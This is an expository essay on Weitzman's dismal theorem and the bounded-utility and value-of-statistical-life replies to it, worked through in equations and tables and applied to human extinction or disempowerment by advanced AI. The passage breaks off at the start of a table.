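# Bounded utility and value-of-life caps as answers to the dismal theorem when the catastrophe is extinction or disempowerment by AI

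## The dismal theorem and the assumptions that produce its infinity

The economist Martin Weitzman published the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns poorly understood catastrophes, and his main example was global warming. Under his assumptions, the expected loss from such a catastrophe has no upper limit, however much evidence a society has gathered about it. Cost–benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the expected loss it prevents, then stops giving usable answers.

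Other economists traced the infinity to the way Weitzman's model values very low consumption. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (William Nordhaus, 2010) and *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Antony Millner, 2013) argue that a suitably bounded utility function removes it. Weitzman removed it by giving a catastrophic end a large but finite price, modelled on the prices people put on small risks to their own lives. These answers came from a debate about climate change, where the fear is a deep fall in consumption. Advanced AI could also lead to human extinction or to permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but irreversibly lose control over their future. Whether a bound or a finite price still works for these outcomes depends on what produces the infinity.

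### Utility, risk and willingness to pay

A utility function assigns each level of consumption a number for how good it is, so that people can compare risky prospects by their average utility. The standard form is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), where c is consumption and a higher η means stronger aversion to risk. When η = 1, U(c) is instead the logarithm of c. When η = 2, a value that Weitzman considers plausible, the formula reduces to U(c) = −1/c. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility is −1 today, −2 at half of today's consumption, and −100 at a hundredth of it. The minus signs have no meaning, since only differences in utility matter.

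Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more small unit of consumption. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), it equals c^(−η), where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With η = 2, marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption, 100 at a tenth of that level and 10,000 at a hundredth.

Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that someone would give up to remove a risk. If consumption starts at 1 and has a 1% chance of falling by 90%, to 0.1, then expected utility with η = 2 is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10), or −1.09. A guaranteed consumption of about 0.92 gives the same utility, so the person would give up roughly 8% of consumption to remove the risk. Willingness to pay rises to about 50% if the possible fall is 99%, and to about 91% if it is 99.9%. Average consumption is about 0.99 in all three cases,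 so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the utility function near zero.

Economists value risks of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $10 million. This rate applies only to small risks, since few people would accept $10 million for certain death.

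The last tool is the fat tail. A probability distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly's (2021) survey of fat tails in environmental economics, gives the probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean as 0.13% under the bell-shaped normal distribution and 1.5% under a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 3. Conte and Kelly, like Millner, reserve the term for tails that shrink as a power of the outcome's size, as the Pareto tail does, while Weitzman applies it to any tail that shrinks more slowly than an exponential, which includes some milder distributions.

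### Weitzman's model

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is set to 1. Future consumption C is uncertain, and Weitzman works with its logarithm, Y = ln C. Y is 0 if consumption stays the same and about −2.3 if it falls by 90%.

He then asks how much present consumption a society would give up for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is the expected marginal utility of future consumption, E[e^(−ηY)], multiplied by a factor β for how much people care about the future. Economists call this the expected stochastic discount factor.

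Suppose first that Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and known spread s. Then expected marginal utility is exp(−ημ + ½η²s²). With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is about 1.65 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, 3,000 when s is 2, and 66 million when s is 3. It rises steeply but is finite for every value of s. Much of applied economics relies on this formula.

Now suppose nobody knows s. In the climate case, s is loosely how strongly the planet and the economy amplify a shock. People estimate it from n past observations, each of which Weitzman suggests thinking of as a scientific study. Before they see any data, their beliefs about s follow the curve s^(−m), where m can be any positive number. (Weitzman calls it k, but Nordhaus uses that letter for something else.) Weitzman defends this shape by arguing that it does not depend on the unit of measurement. When Bayes' rule combines these beliefs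 with the data, each observation multiplies the curve by another factor of 1/s for very large values of s, so after n observations beliefs fall off as s^(−(m+n)).

More data make the exponent larger, but the curve remains a power law. Y then has a Student-t distribution, which looks like a slightly flattened normal distribution in the middle but shrinks only as a power law at its ends. Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) explains that a probability distribution over probability distributions is more spread out than any one of them, and that past samples contain too few extreme events to make the tail thin again.

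The infinity comes from multiplying marginal utility by probability density. As Y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially, while the density shrinks only as a power of |Y|. With η = 2, m + n = 10 and constants left out, the product is about 0.002 at Y = −5, 0.05 at Y = −10 and above 20,000 at Y = −20. Expected marginal utility is the area under the curve of this product, which is infinite because the curve keeps rising as Y falls. With m + n = 100, the curve starts rising only below Y = −50, but the area is still infinite.

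Weitzman proved the result for almost any original distribution of Y, and for every utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. His formal statement sets a small lower bound on consumption and shows that expected marginal utility grows without limit as that bound falls. Michael Schwarz had already proved in 1999 that the tail follows a power law, and John Geweke had published the Student-t example in 2001. Millner describes Weitzman's contribution as combining the two and working out what they meant for climate economics.

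At Y = −20, a person who now lives on $30,000 a year would have less than a hundredth of a cent a year. People would die long before consumption fell that far, so the infinity comes from a region where the model assigns consumption levels to people who could not be alive.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He agreed that no society would give up all its output, and that one can easily make the infinity finite by trimming the distribution or changing the utility function. But he argued that the finite number then depends heavily on how one does the trimming, which nobody knows much about. He concluded that cost–benefit analysis of such risks will be imprecise, and that the treatment of extreme outcomes can matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had mostly been arguing about.

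### Nordhaus's simpler version

Nordhaus gets a similar result from a much simpler model. He keeps CRRA utility, writes α for η, and assumes α is above 1. His only assumption about the distribution is that the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, with k positive. The smaller k is, the more likely very low consumption is and the fatter the tail.

Near zero, utility is proportional to −c^(1−α), so utility times the density is proportional to −c^(k+1−α). Expected utility is the area under that curve. The area under c^p from zero is finite only if p > −1, so expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − α > 0. Marginal utility is c^(−α), whose exponent is lower by 1, so expected marginal utility is finite only if k + 1 − α > 0.

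In Nordhaus's first case, α = 3.5 and k = 1, the two test values are −0.5 and −1.5, so both expectations are infinite. In his second, α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the test value for expected utility is 1, so expected utility is finite. Nordhaus describes expected marginal utility as finite here too, but its test value is exactly 0, which fails his own condition. The curve is 1/c, and the area under it grows without limit, though very slowly, as c approaches zero. An α of 2.4 would make both expectations finite, and the slip does not affect his general point that an infinity requires a very fat tail or a very strong aversion to risk, not just a fat tail.

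That seems to contradict Weitzman, who got an infinity for any positive η. Nordhaus explains that his own fat tail applies to the level of consumption, while Weitzman's applies to its logarithm. In terms of levels, the density of Weitzman's distribution near zero behaves roughly like 1/c, which corresponds to a k of about −1. Nordhaus excludes this case by assuming that k is positive. At k = −1 the test value for expected marginal utility is −α, so every risk-averse person fails the test.

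Weitzman's theorem is about expected marginal utility, whereas Nordhaus mostly works with expected utility. The published version of his paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), describes the theorem as a result about an indefinitely large expected loss. In his simplified model, expected marginal utility is infinite but the expected loss is finite when k + 1 ≤ α < k + 2.

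### Three kinds of bound

Much of the debate is about whether utility should be "bounded", a word that covers several conditions with different effects.

Utility is bounded below if it cannot fall beneath some floor. This condition keeps the expected loss from a catastrophe finite. For instance, with η = 0.5, CRRA utility is 2√c, which is 0 at zero consumption. A person with this utility function would give up about 2% of consumption to remove a 1% chance of having nothing.

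The utility function 2√c has marginal utility 1/√c, which grows without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Weitzman's theorem therefore applies to it, and expected marginal utility is infinite even though the expected loss is modest.

Utility is bounded above if it cannot rise past some ceiling. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, which approaches 0 as consumption grows. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is −1, so no increase in consumption could add more than one unit, while halving consumption would subtract one. A ceiling does not limit the harm from consumption falling to zero. It matters when the loss is a good future that never happens, because it limits how good that future could have been.

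| CRRA utility with | Bounded below? | Marginal utility finite at zero? | Bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| η between 0 and 1 | Yes | No | No |
| η = 1 | No | No | No |
| η above 1 | No | No | Yes |

Millner sets these conditions against older results in decision theory. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that only a bounded utility function can rank every possible gamble. With an unbounded one, somebody can always construct a version of the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble with infinite expected value. Kenneth Arrow later found a weaker requirement for gambles whose average payoff is finite. If utility rises with consumption, rises ever more slowly, and is bounded below, then expected utility exists for all of them, and marginal utility at zero may be infinite. CRRA utility meets Arrow's conditions only when η is below 1. For expected marginal utility to exist as well, marginal utility at zero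 must be finite, and CRRA utility never satisfies that for any positive η. Seen this way, Millner writes, the dismal theorem is "unsurprising", since it applies a familiar function outside the range in which it works. (HARA utility, a related form that he prefers, keeps both utility and marginal utility finite at zero.)

### Replies that leave the utility function alone

Some critics tried to remove the infinity without changing the utility function, by denying either that the tail is fat or that an infinite marginal value matters for policy.

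Nordhaus argued against fat tails using two kinds of data. From an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years, he derived an upper limit of roughly 12°C on the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide could cause, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. He also measured falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was between 3.7 and 4.5 for the larger falls and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that with an exponent of 3, the infinity would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. But the threshold is actually 3, because his estimates describe the cumulative distribution, whose exponent is one higher than the k of the density. Every country in the sample also still had people and an economy after its disaster.

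Millner agrees that Weitzman's derivation of the fat tail can be challenged, because Weitzman did not have to use the prior s^(−m). The principle of maximum entropy, another respected rule for representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior, and Millner points out that the final distribution is then thin-tailed. This is true in his sense of the term, since the tail no longer follows a power law. But expected marginal utility is still infinite in Weitzman's normal example, because its value for a given s grows like exp(½η²s²) and an exponential prior shrinks too slowly to offset that growth.

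Millner also accepts that physics may limit warming at any particular date, because a very sensitive climate takes much longer to adjust and its hottest outcomes therefore lie far in the future. But a limit on temperature does not guarantee that consumption stays above zero. Standard climate models assume that some consumption remains at every finite temperature. He observes that this includes an average temperature at the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some attainable temperature, the infinity returns. Millner cites work by Simon Dietz in which an established climate-economy model reached zero consumption with a climate sensitivity of only 3°C, well within the range that scientists consider likely.

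The reply about policy starts from Nordhaus's point that Weitzman's model contains no policies. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that where Weitzman's discount factor applies, the best amount to spend on protection is finite. Larry Karp reached the same conclusion. An infinite expected marginal utility describes the value of the first tiny amount of consumption sent to the future. Once a reasonable amount has arrived, nobody there has zero consumption, and further units have an ordinary value.

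For example, suppose future consumption is 1 with a probability of 99% and 0 with a probability of 1%, η is 2, and the present and future have equal weight. The first small amount transferred to the future is infinitely valuable, yet the best transfer is only about 13% of present consumption. According to Conte and Kelly, Karp argues that society would never transfer more than half of its present consumption.

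Millner objects that this assumes a transfer that is certain to arrive. Cutting emissions makes the worst temperatures less likely but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption. He therefore lets the density of temperature T shrink as T^(−g), where spending on abatement can raise g, and lets consumption fall as T^(−γ) at high temperatures. Expected utility is then finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1). With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's own climate model, and g = 2, which a simple model of climate feedbacks implies, η has to be below 1.5. With the same g and γ at about 6.7, a later estimate of Weitzman's, η has to be below 1.15. At η = 2, both cases give an infinite loss unless abatement thins the tail considerably. If no level of abatement thins it enough, both marginal and total willingness to pay are infinite.

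The transfer argument fails more simply for extinction because, as Conte and Kelly remark, any consumption sent to the future is presumably lost if the world ends. The remaining option is to make extinction less likely, and Horowitz and Lange's result offers no reassurance about that kind of policy.

### Extinction without a fat tail

A much shorter argument, which doesn't involve tails, produces the same infinity. Millner states that if relative risk aversion is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected welfare diverge. If p is the probability of zero consumption, expected utility contains the term p × U(0), and under CRRA utility with η of 1 or more, U(0) is minus infinity. This argument doesn't need the unknown scale parameter, the prior or the finite data. A prospect with two possible outcomes, today's consumption or none, has no tail and still produces an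 infinite expected loss.

If extinction counts as zero consumption, evidence that the tail is thin does not remove the infinity. Nordhaus's example is an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under CRRA utility with α above 1, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−20), or 10^(−1,000,000). He considers this conclusion plainly unrealistic, and it is his main reason for wanting a different utility function.

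The infinity also makes it impossible to rank policies that reduce the risk of extinction without eliminating it. Suppose one programme would cut the probability of extinction from 10% to 5%, and another, at the same cost, from 10% to 0.1%. Expected utility is minus infinity under both, and under doing nothing. Maximising expected utility would justify spending almost everything to remove the risk completely, but no known policy would bring it to exactly zero. CRRA utility with η of 1 or more therefore gives no guidance on the choices governments face.

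Weitzman knew that his theorem applied beyond climate change. He listed "maybe half a dozen or so" other threats that might compare with it at their worst: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He wrote that each might deserve its own application of the theorem, although his intuition was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He gave reasons for two of them. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, and natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations without producing the kind of takeover that people fear from genetically modified crops. He gave no comparable reason for considering runaway computer systems less critical.

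Nordhaus also listed other tail events that deserve attention, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Enslaved people would still consume, so the argument that zero consumption implies an infinite loss does not apply to enslavement.

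## The case for a bounded utility function

Nordhaus's asteroid example gives the simplest reason for changing the utility function. Under CRRA utility, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however improbable the impact. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as "extremely but not infinitely undesirable". Health economists similarly put a finite value on preventing a statistical death. Nordhaus adds that real societies tolerate a tiny probability of ruin if removing it would be ruinously expensive.

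If utility has a floor, the size of the probability matters again. Suppose η is 2, $10 trillion is a tenth of a year's consumption, and extinction is 1,000 units of utility worse than today. Giving up a tenth of consumption lowers utility from −1 to about −1.11, so spending the $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid is worthwhile if the probability of impact is above roughly 1 in 9,000. If extinction is a million units worse than today, the threshold is 1 in 9 million. To justify the spending at a probability of 10^(−20), extinction would have to be about 10^19 units worse.

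A floor also lets us compare programmes that reduce the risk of extinction without eliminating it. If extinction is 1,000 units worse than today, cutting its probability from 10% to 5% prevents an expected loss of 50 units, and cutting it from 10% to 0.1% prevents 99.

Nordhaus first critiqued the theorem in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). Reporting on that paper in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, the journalist Ronald Bailey contrasted the $10 trillion with the perhaps $4 million a year that humanity spends on the asteroid threat. Low spending is weak evidence about how bad extinction would be, since governments may neglect the danger. But no society comes close to the almost unlimited spending that CRRA utility implies.

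### When expected utility exists

The asteroid would reduce everyone's consumption to zero. CRRA utility can also fail when consumption never reaches zero. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that consumption falls to 1/2 of today's level, a 1/4 chance that it falls to 1/4, a 1/8 chance that it falls to 1/8, and so on. Average consumption is then a third of today's level. With η = 2, each outcome adds −1 to expected utility (1/8 × −8, for instance). There are infinitely many outcomes, so expected utility is minus infinity.

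This is a mirror image of the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a player wins 2^n dollars with probability 1/2^n. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky notes in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000) that a bounded utility function is sufficient but not necessary to avoid the paradox, since Bernoulli had already solved it with logarithmic utility. Menger's 1934 result shows that Bernoulli's solution fails if the prizes grow faster. With prizes of e^(2^n) dollars, expected logarithmic utility is infinite again, and a similar change to the prizes makes expected utility infinite for any other utility function that is unbounded above.

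Arrow's 1974 result covers gambles with a finite average payoff, including the one with shrinking consumption. If each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, the utility function lies below some straight line, so expected utility can't be infinitely high when the average payoff is finite. A floor on utility keeps expected utility from being minus infinity. Millner reports that in 2009 Arrow also traced the dismal theorem to the choice of utility function.

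These results don't determine where the floor should be. A floor 1,000 units below today's utility satisfies Arrow's conditions, and so does one 10^19 units below it.

### Millner's HARA function

Millner proposes harmonic absolute risk aversion (HARA) utility, which finance economists already use widely:

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η)

Here c is consumption, ν is a positive number that keeps utility finite at zero consumption, and ζ sets the units. (ζ has to be negative when η is above 1. Millner's stated condition gives it the opposite sign, which would make utility fall as consumption rises, but the sign cancels out of his results.)

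If ν is 0, this is CRRA utility. If ν is positive, it is CRRA utility applied to consumption plus a fixed amount, ην, that no disaster can take away. With η = 4, the fixed amount is 0.4% of today's consumption if ν = 0.001 and four times today's consumption if ν = 1. Relative risk aversion is c/(ν + c/η), which approaches η at very high consumption and 0 as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's theorem requires relative risk aversion to stay above zero, so it does not apply.

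Millner tested the function by calculating the expected stochastic discount factor, the value today of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. He set η to 4 and β, the weight on the future, to 1. He gave the logarithm of future consumption a Cauchy distribution, a Student-t distribution with a very fat tail. Under the standard Cauchy distribution, there is a 7% chance that consumption falls by more than 99%.

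He found that the discount factor varies about 10^8-fold between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but changes relatively little above ν = 1. The table gives values for the standard Cauchy distribution, with today's consumption and marginal utility both set to 1.

| ν | Fixed amount added to consumption | Relative risk aversion today | Marginal utility at zero consumption | Stochastic discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
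| 0.001 | 0.004 | 3.98 | 4 billion | 180 million |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 460,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 150 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Millner suggests that HARA utility with ν above 1 might be a good alternative to CRRA utility. But relative risk aversion at today's consumption is 1/(ν + 1/η), so if ν is above 1, risk aversion today is below 1 whatever the value of η. The usual range in macroeconomics and finance is 1.5 to 4, according to Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. A ν of 0.25 fits that range and gives a discount factor of only 3.5, so Millner's argument doesn't need a ν as high as 1. (Each choice of ν also implies a value of a statistical life, which provides another check on it.)

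### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, limits marginal utility directly. He accepts that it should be very large near zero consumption, which usually means death, but sees no reason for it to be infinite. The limit might be the value of a statistical life, or a large multiple of it if the catastrophe also prevented future generations from existing.

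In Pindyck's model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1+T), so 10°C of warming causes a 91% loss. Nordhaus's own climate model gives a loss of 19% at that temperature. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1+T)². Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, both set to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential distribution and 4.1% under the Pareto. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the exponential and 1.7% under the Pareto. Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

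He then stops marginal utility from rising once warming reaches a cap. With the cap at 5°C, his formulas give an expected marginal utility of 10.4 under the thin tail and 7.9 under the fat one. The thin tail gives the higher figure for every cap up to nearly 10°C. If marginal utility also triples at the cap, the thin tail gives the higher figure for caps up to 6°C, while a cap at 15°C gives about 30 under the fat tail and 13 under the thin one.

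The thin-tailed exponential distribution can give the higher result because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C compared with 23% under the Pareto distribution. A low cap gives less weight to extreme temperatures, which are more likely under the Pareto distribution. Pindyck gets similar results with η = 3, but over a smaller range of caps. If he instead raises the average warming under the exponential distribution from 2°C to 3°C, the range becomes much larger. He concludes that knowing whether the tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself.

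Pindyck treats expected marginal utility as the benefit of a policy that reduces warming, but it is the value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption, which is different in his model. With η = 2, utility is −(1+T), so each degree of warming lowers utility by one unit at any temperature. The expected loss is therefore finite under both distributions, even without a cap. To prevent all warming, society would give up 75% of its consumption under the Pareto distribution and 67% under the exponential. With a cap at 10°C and no tripling, the figures are 65% and 67%. The cap still reverses which distribution justifies the larger sacrifice, but the difference is finite even without it.

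Extinction does not come in degrees, so whether the tail is fat or thin matters less for extinction than for warming. Pindyck makes a similar point about climate change. He thinks that if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and people can reduce it, they should do so without waiting for a debate about utility functions.

He adds that a society facing several such threats has to consider them together. If it would pay 10% of its output to remove any one of twelve catastrophes, it cannot pay 120% to remove them all, so it has to pay less for each. A bounded utility function makes this budgeting possible.

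### Small probabilities

Millner also argues that if utility is bounded, extremely improbable outcomes do not affect which policy is best, even if ν is so close to zero that the expected loss is enormous. He relies on a theorem of Chichilnisky's about choices between two risky options.

Suppose that utility is bounded and that option x has higher expected utility than option y. Then, by the theorem, there is a probability ε, above zero, such that x still ranks above y however the outcomes of x and y are changed on any event less probable than ε.

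For the proof, let δ be the gap in expected utility between the two options, and let K be the bound, so that utility lies between −K and K. Changing an outcome can change its utility by at most 2K. If the event has a probability below δ/(6K), the change alters each option's expected utility by less than δ/3. The two alterations together are less than δ, so the order of the options stays the same.

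The threshold therefore depends on how much the options differ. If K is 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 when the options differ by 0.06 units and 1 in 100 million when they differ by 0.00006 units. A smaller ν increases K relative to ordinary gains and losses, which lowers the threshold further.

The theorem never justifies ignoring the risk that distinguishes two options. Suppose two AI policies have the same cost and the same results, except that one prevents extinction in an event with probability p. The gap between them is at most 2Kp, so the threshold is at most p/3. However small p is, it is above the threshold, and the event decides the ranking. Millner concludes that a bound on utility completely resolves the problem the dismal theorem poses for policy choice. That is too strong, because the bounded-utility theorem guarantees a threshold for each pair of options but no single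 threshold for all pairs. It also has no direct bearing on probabilities as high as 1% or 10%, which some people assign to extinction by AI.

Chichilnisky herself considers the result a defect of expected utility, because it biases decisions against projects that prevent rare catastrophes. She proposes axioms that require sensitivity to both small and large probabilities. The resulting rule adds to expected utility a second term that responds only to outcomes in the most remote states of the world. Her example is an electricity company that maximises expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout.

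She supports the change with an experiment based on the Allais paradox. Most subjects preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, is consistent with both choices, so the experiment is evidence against expected utility in general more than against a bound. Her own rule also has a finite version of the asteroid problem. The weight on its second term does not shrink with the probability of the remote states, so society would make a fixed sacrifice to improve their outcomes however improbable they were.

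### Whether the bound is arbitrary

In his 2009 paper, Weitzman anticipated the proposal to bound utility. He wrote that it is "easy to put arbitrary bounds on utility functions", but that the resulting number depends on parameters "that we really do not understand".

His own model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose η is 2 and consumption cannot fall below 1% of today's level. Marginal utility then cannot exceed 10,000. Lowering the floor to 0.1% raises the maximum 100-fold, to a million. If the density of log consumption shrinks as a power law with an exponent of 10, the probability of falling to the floor drops only about 38-fold, so the worst outcomes contribute more to the total than before. Lowering the floor to 0.01% raises the maximum another 100-fold, while the probability drops only about 13-fold.

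Enough data would steepen the power law until the worst outcomes became negligible at any fixed floor, but however much data there is, a low enough floor makes them dominate. Weitzman concludes that an analyst who chooses a floor can always be asked how much the answer depends on it. In his view, the only legitimate escape is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, as when a project affects only a small part of a society's wealth, whereas extinction would affect all of it.

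In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman points out that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility in all of his climate modelling. Weitzman argues that if Nordhaus now rejects that function because it gives extreme results, then Nordhaus's moderate policy recommendations also depend on an uncertain choice of function.

Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would dissolve in a "sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman calls this rhetorical excess. He lists a few comparable threats and says their existence is no reason to neglect climate change. His answer addresses the number of threats but leaves the problem of infinite losses unsolved, since even two such losses cannot be ranked against each other.

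Weitzman also argues that a policymaker who gives 50% probability to a fat-tailed model and 50% to a thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because the two possible errors have such unequal consequences. If one expert calls fire insurance unnecessary for a house and an equally credible expert calls it essential, the owner should not decide by tossing a coin. This is persuasive if the worst outcomes are bad enough. But in Pindyck's example with a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed model gives the higher value, so Weitzman is already assuming that any cap is high.

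Millner's first reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that a bounded utility function need not produce an arbitrarily large stochastic discount factor. With ν at 1 or above, the factor is about 1 even when the tail is extremely fat.

Millner's second reply is that a bound looks arbitrary only to someone who regards CRRA utility as the natural starting point, and CRRA utility is itself a choice. The axioms of expected utility theory do not specify a utility function, so economists have to supply one that reflects their values. He suspects that they use CRRA utility because it is mathematically convenient, and that they have come to treat a tool as if it were a theory.

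The second reply refutes the idea that CRRA utility deserves special status, but it doesn't establish the right value of ν. Ordinary attitudes to risk only partly determine that value, because risk aversion today depends on both ν and η. It equals 2 when ν is 0.25 and η is 4, and also when ν is 0.001 and η is about 2.004. People with these two utility functions would make nearly the same choices about small risks. Yet marginal utility at zero consumption is 16 times today's level under the first function and about 256,000 times under the second.

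Evidence about larger losses could help distinguish the two cases. At half of today's consumption, relative risk aversion would be 1.3 in the first and still 2 in the second. But nobody can observe choices made at consumption levels too low to survive on, and U(0) depends on that part of the curve. Millner accepts that anyone who uses HARA utility still has to justify a particular ν, and that society still has to decide how bad a catastrophe that killed everyone would be.

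### From individual to social utility

Even if each person's utility function has a floor, the total for society may not. Millner shows this with an example in which everybody has the same consumption in every outcome but people differ in their attitudes to risk. Each person's utility is

U(c; φ) = −(v + c)^(−φ)

where v is a positive number shared by everyone and a higher φ means stronger aversion to risk. At zero consumption, utility is −v^(−φ), which is finite for every person.

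Millner gives φ a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ. This distribution is thin-tailed, so very high values of φ are extremely rare. He then adds up everyone's utility, an approach that the economist John Harsanyi defended with axioms. The sum contains a factor of exp(−φ[ln(v + c) + 1/θ]). If the expression in square brackets is positive, this factor shrinks as φ increases and the sum is finite. If it is negative, the factor grows and the sum is minus infinity.

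The boundary is at consumption c* = e^(−1/θ) − v. It is above zero when 1/θ is smaller than ln(1/v). For a gamma distribution, 1/θ is the mean of φ divided by its variance, so social utility is more likely to be unbounded when people disagree strongly about risk.

For example, let v be 0.1, k be 2 and θ be 1, so φ averages 2. The boundary is then about 27% of today's consumption. Average utility is −0.8 at today's consumption, −4.2 at half of it and about −143 at 30% of it. Below the boundary, average utility is minus infinity even without a fat tail, and even while people still have something to consume. By contrast, a person with φ = 2 has a utility of only −100 at zero consumption.

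Millner applies this to Nordhaus's argument about asteroids. Governments spend little on asteroid defence, but the small group of people who make those decisions is unlikely to include the most risk-averse members of society. Low spending therefore does not show that society as a whole would be willing to pay little. His result also depends on everyone facing the same risk at the same time. A well-known theorem by Arrow and Robert Lind holds that a government can largely disregard risks that it spreads over many people, but it assumes that those risks are independent, whereas extinction would kill everyone together.

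The example has several weak points, some of which Millner acknowledges. The infinity requires v to be below 1. It also requires some people to have arbitrarily high φ, which is impossible in a finite population. Among 8 billion people with the distribution above, the most risk-averse person would have a φ of about 26 and a utility at zero consumption of around −10^26. The population average would be finite but below −10^16, and almost all of it would come from a handful of people. Removing the infinity therefore leaves a huge number that depends on details nobody can measure, which is Weitzman's complaint about bounds in general.

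Millner also mentions doubts about Harsanyi's method. Replacing it with John Rawls's principle of maximising the position of the worst-off person does not help, because that makes welfare unbounded at any consumption level below 1 − v (90% of today's consumption in the example). But both approaches assume that the formula for U(c; φ) measures everyone's utility on a common scale.

Choices between risky prospects do not reveal such a scale, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by 1,000 would leave that person's choices unchanged. Suppose society instead gives each person a utility of 0 at zero consumption and 1 at today's level of consumption. Each person's attitude to risk stays the same, but nobody can lose more than one unit from a fall in consumption, so the average loss cannot exceed one unit. Whether the most risk-averse people dominate therefore depends on how society compares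 one person's losses with another's.

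## The case for capping the loss at a value of life, and what the cap should be

A floor under the utility function makes the expected loss finite, but people's ordinary choices about money do not show how low the floor is. Weitzman bases it on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. He suggests that a society deciding how much to spend on preventing its own ruin faces much the same problem as a person deciding how much to spend on safety, so he treats ruin as death and gives it a finite price, λ, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person.

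He concedes that the analogy may seem artificial, but he thinks the other ways of making the model finite are even more artificial. The analogy at least connects the floor to something economists have measured.

### From a price on death to a floor

Suppose a person dies if consumption falls to some level D, and let the utility of death be 0. Above D, Weitzman uses CRRA utility, shifted so that it starts from 0 at D:

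U(C) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η))/(1−η)

Today's consumption is 1. Now suppose the person takes on a small probability q of dying and receives extra consumption A in return. The exchange is fair if

(1 − q) × U(1 + A) = U(1)

The risk costs the person q × U(1) in expected utility. The extra consumption adds about A, because marginal utility at today's consumption is 1. The exchange is therefore fair when A = q × U(1), and the price per unit of risk, A/q, is U(1). This is λ:

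λ = (D^(1−η) − 1)/(η − 1)

Solving for D gives Weitzman's floor:

D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

So λ is the distance between today's utility and the floor. In the asteroid example, an extinction 1,000 units worse than today gives λ = 1,000. When η = 2, the formula reduces to D = 1/(1 + λ), which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000.

Most of this framework already existed. Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz had introduced the same measure in 1977 as the "fear of ruin", and Robert Hall and Charles Jones had used almost the same utility function to explain spending on health. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), an earlier version of Weitzman's paper, adds that λ can be arbitrarily large only if η is at least 1. With η = 0.5, for example, λ cannot exceed 2 even if the floor is zero.

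### What people would pay to remove the risk

A person who gives up a share w of consumption to remove the risk keeps 1 − w for certain. The largest acceptable share satisfies

U(1 − w) = (1 − q) × U(1)

With η = 2, U(C) is 1 + λ − 1/C, and U(1) is λ. Substituting these gives 1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, and therefore

w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and the probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%. Then qλ is 5 and w is 5/6, which matches his figure of about 83% of consumption. The table gives w for other values.

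| Probability of ruin | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
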